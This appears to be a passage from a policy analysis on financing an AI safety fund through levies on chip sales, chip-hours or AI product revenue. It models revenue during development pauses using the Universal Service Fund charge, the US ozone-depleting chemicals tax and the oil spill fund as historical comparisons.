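When sales grow, a lower tax rate raises the same amount. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 21 per cent from the previous quarter. At that pace, raising $10 billion a year would take 2.3 per cent of sales, down from 2.8 per cent at the previous quarter's pace.

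The figures for AI revenue are less certain. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. Investors had estimated $70 billion because they applied OpenAI's growth figure to the wrong starting point, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains. A government that had relied on that estimate would have set a rate of 6.6 per cent and fallen $1.3 billion short.

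Actual sales are a safer basis for a budget. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so a levy would need one definition for both.

Profit depends even more on definitions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic, so neither would owe a profit levy. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for Anthropic in the same quarter, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. A 10 per cent levy would raise either nothing or about $185 million from Anthropic that quarter, depending on which costs the law let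 it exclude.

The last row of the table assumes that Nvidia keeps its gross margin of 74.8 per cent, doesn't cut its other costs and pays tax at 21 per cent. A windfall levy would need somewhat higher rates than these, because it exempts a normal return.

### A telephone charge that keeps rising

A target-revenue levy resets its rate regularly so that it raises a fixed sum. The United States has used one since the 1990s to pay for the Universal Service Fund, which spends about $8 billion a year on rural broadband networks and on cheaper phone and internet service for poor households, schools, libraries and health centres. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls. Every quarter, a non-profit called the Universal Service Administrative Company estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission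 then sets the rate.

The revenue has shrunk as people make fewer traditional calls. The analyst Billy Jack Gregg says in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026) that it fell from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025. That fall alone would have multiplied the rate by 2.3. The fund's costs have grown slowly, from about $6 billion in 2010 to $8–9 billion in recent years.

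The first three rates below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025), and the next two come from its *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). The last two come from Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026) and *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

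| Quarter | Rate | Charge on $20 of interstate calls |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 36.0% | $7.20 |
| October–December 2025 | 38.1% | $7.62 |
| January–March 2026 | 37.6% | $7.52 |
| April–June 2026 | 37.0% | $7.40 |
| July–September 2026 | 38.8% | $7.76 |
| October–December 2026 | 42.0% | $8.40 |
| January–March 2027 (proposed) | 48.3% | $9.66 |

Many companies add the charge to their customers' bills, so the people who still make these calls pay more because others have stopped. But the levy has worked in the sense that the fund has kept paying for its programmes.

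One-off savings have only delayed the increases. Gregg expected a rate of 42.3 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, but the FCC used $125 million of unspent school funds to hold it at 38.8 per cent. The rate reached 42 per cent the next quarter.

The obvious remedy is a larger base. Comcast's fixed broadband revenue was more than $6.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the Universal Service Fund's whole base was about $5.2 billion. But Congress has failed for years to agree on a new base. Broadband companies want large technology companies to pay, and the technology companies object. The FCC could have charged broadband providers in 2024, but its chair at the time feared that customers' bills would go up. John Windhausen, who helped draft the 1996 law behind the fund, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor to Hit 37% in Q2* (2026) that the funding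 method is "not sustainable the way it is right now."

A safety levy could avoid this deadlock if the original law named a second tax base and the levy rate that would bring it into use. For example, the law could automatically add a charge on AI revenue once the rate of a chip levy passed 5 per cent. Companies would know about the second charge from the start, and its opponents would need a new law to stop it.

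The telephone charge also shows where a resetting rate is open to legal challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to set the rate, because Congress had given it enough guidance. But in October 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the 38.1 per cent rate for late 2025. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (2026) explains that the FCC had relied on projections from USAC, which Congress had never authorised it to create. The ruling directly affects only that quarter, but the group that brought the case has challenged every later rate. The law for a safety levy should therefore set out how to calculate the target and name the body that calculates it.

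Virginia's capped electricity tax for data centres gets a similar result without resetting its rate. Techstrong IT reports that operators can get refunds of any revenue above the $600 million cap. A federal tax of 0.8 cents per kWh would raise $1.41 billion from 176 billion kWh. With a similar cap of $1 billion, the government would refund $410 million, and electricity use could fall by 29 per cent before revenue dropped below the cap. However, operators would have to lend the government the excess until it paid the refunds.

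### When no rate is high enough

Telephone revenue took two decades to fall by half, but a capacity freeze could cut chip sales by far more than half in a year. The table starts from Nvidia's current data-centre sales and shows the tax rate needed to raise $10 billion each year. Like the earlier replacement example, it assumes that the number of chips in service has doubled every year, that each chip lasts five years, and that companies buy only replacements during the freeze. The last two columns use the low and high elasticities, 0.2 and 2, from the earlier chip example.

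| Year of the freeze | Sales before any response to the levy | Rate if buyers hardly respond | Rate if they respond strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 billion | 40% | No rate is enough |
| 2 | $54 billion | 19% | No rate is enough |
| 3 | $108 billion | 9.5% | 12% |
| 4 | $215 billion | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 5 | $430 billion | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The reason is that a higher rate also drives buyers away:

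revenue = rate × base × (1 − elasticity × rate)

At an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 25 per cent, where it equals an eighth of the original base, or only $3.4 billion in the first year. A formula that raised the rate further to try to reach $10 billion would collect less. The law should therefore set a maximum rate and provide another source of money for years when the levy reaches that maximum.

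The United States taxed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals while it was phasing them out. They were widely used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. Congress began taxing them in 1990, while an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, cut their production. The first rate was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

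The tax on a pound of any chemical is the base rate multiplied by a factor for the damage that chemical does. CFC-12, the coolant in most car air conditioners at the time, has a factor of 1, so its makers and importers paid the full base rate. The figures below come mainly from two articles by the IRS economist Boroshok, *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*.

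| Year | Base rate per pound | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |
| 1998 | $6.70 | about $150 million |

The 1998 receipts are for the fiscal year and follow from percentages in Francis's *Federal Excise Taxes, Including the Slow Death of Expired Taxes*.

When the rate doubled in 1993, receipts rose by only 30 per cent. After that, receipts fell every time the rate went up. Companies sold or used 375 million pounds of the chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995. To collect as much from these sales and uses in 1995 as in 1993, Congress would have needed a base rate of about $8.65 a pound, even if the higher rate had not reduced sales or use any further. Boroshok attributes the decline to production limits and new substitutes as well as the tax, so we can't tell from these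 figures how much of the decline the tax caused.

Production limits would have raised prices even without a tax. As Boroshok points out, the tax took revenue that would otherwise have gone to the producers. A levy on computing during a capacity freeze could work the same way, since data-centre owners would charge more for a limited supply.

Companies also stocked up before the ban on new production took effect in January 1996. Their taxable inventories grew by 35 per cent during 1993 and another 7 per cent during 1994. Congress had anticipated this and required owners of stored chemicals to pay the difference between the old and new rates every 1 January, so buying early saved them no tax. A chip levy whose rate went up each year would need the same rule for chips in storage.

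The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals is still in force, although most of the activity it taxed has ended. *26 USC 4681* raises the rate by 45 cents a pound every year, to $19.30 in 2026. The money has always gone to the general budget, so no agency had to cut staff when receipts fell. A safety fund with the same income would have lost almost a third of it between 1993 and 1995, and about four-fifths by 1998.

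### Saving before the pause

A reserve can pay for safety work in the years when a levy can't. Suppose the work costs $10 billion at the start of each year of a five-year pause, and the levy raises nothing once the pause begins. The reserve must hold $50 billion on the first day of the pause, or $46.3 billion if it earns 4 per cent interest a year. Suppose also that the government saves everything the levy raises before the pause, which is $10 billion in the first year and more each year after that as the levy's base grows.

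| Annual growth in receipts | Years of levy needed, no interest | Years of levy needed, 4% interest | Reserve after two years, 4% interest | Years of pause that reserve would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $20.4 billion | 2.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | $22.4 billion | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | $25.4 billion | 2.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | $30.4 billion | 3.2 |

Growth matters much more than interest. An industry that doubled every year could fund a five-year pause with three years of payments, and more than half of the money would come in the third year.

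The last two columns show the danger of an early pause. If receipts grow by 50 per cent a year and the pause begins after two years, the reserve runs out about halfway through the pause. To make it last all five years, the levy would have to raise another $4.5 billion a year during the pause. That would be 3.1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales if those sales had fallen by two-thirds, compared with 7 per cent if there were no reserve.

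In Plan A the pause begins in 2035, which leaves plenty of time to save. But an accident could lead governments to pause within months. To build the full reserve in one year, they would have to take almost 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

A reserve can stop growing once it covers the whole pause. The oil spill tax stopped for a year from July 1993 because the fund's uncommitted balance had passed the legal limit, then $1 billion. An AI levy could likewise drop to a lower rate once the reserve was full, and the limit could rise if the expected cost of the pause rose.

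Lawmakers would be strongly tempted to spend the money on something else, since $46 billion is nearly five times the $9.6 billion that the oil spill fund held at the end of fiscal 2024. American trust funds also hold their savings in government bonds. The reserve would give a safety fund a legal claim on the money, but the Treasury would still have to raise it through taxes or new borrowing when the fund cashed in its bonds.

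The fund should also keep some money in reserve for refunds. Francis reports that the government paid out more than $846 million, after inflation, in net adjustments to the oil windfall profit tax between fiscal 1989 and 1998, when the repealed tax brought in almost no new revenue to cover them.

### Combining levies

Combining two levies can give a fund a steadier income than either alone if their worst years come in different kinds of pause. The table shows what several levies would raise in a bad year, ignoring growth, if each had raised $10 billion in the year before the pause and its rate stayed the same. It assumes that chip-hours in use and chip sales fall roughly as they did in the earlier examples, except that chip sales stay level in a narrow pause.

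The figures for product revenue are guesses. Revenue falls by 30 per cent in a narrow pause, once open-weight rivals catch up. It stays level in a research pause, which stops those rivals too, and falls by 10 per cent in a capacity freeze.

| Source of the $10 billion | Narrow pause | Research pause | Capacity freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
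| Chip-hours in use | $9.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Product revenue | $7.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Half chip-hours, half product revenue | $8.25 billion | $8.75 billion | $8.25 billion |
| 40% chip-hours, 40% product revenue, 20% chip sales | $8.6 billion | $8.3 billion | $7.3 billion |

An even mix of levies on chip-hours and product revenue never raises less than $8.25 billion, while the chip-hour levy alone falls to $7.5 billion and the product-revenue levy alone to $7 billion. Adding more levies is not always safer. Including chip sales makes the mix worse in a capacity freeze, because chip sales fall much further than anything else.

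In a research pause, chip-hours would fall at once and then recover, whereas product revenue would probably weaken later. So a fund that relied on both would be less likely to have its lowest receipts from each in the same year.

Before the pause, the half-and-half mix would charge about 4.1 cents per H100-equivalent hour in use and 3.8 per cent of revenue if only OpenAI and Anthropic paid the revenue levy. Raising both rates by 21 per cent would restore the full $10 billion in the worst case, as long as the increase didn't shrink either base. The rate of a levy on chip sales alone would have to triple in a capacity freeze.

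The drawback of using two levies is more paperwork and two charges on the same activity. A developer would pay once for running its model and again when a customer bought the answer. The government couldn't let the developer deduct one charge from the other, because the fund would then lose much of the revenue from the second levy.

A mix also greatly reduces the reserve the fund needs. If the fund fell $1.75 billion short in every year of a five-year pause, it would need savings of about $8.1 billion at 4 per cent interest, which is less than the levy raises in one year. If it had no income during the pause, it would need $46.3 billion.
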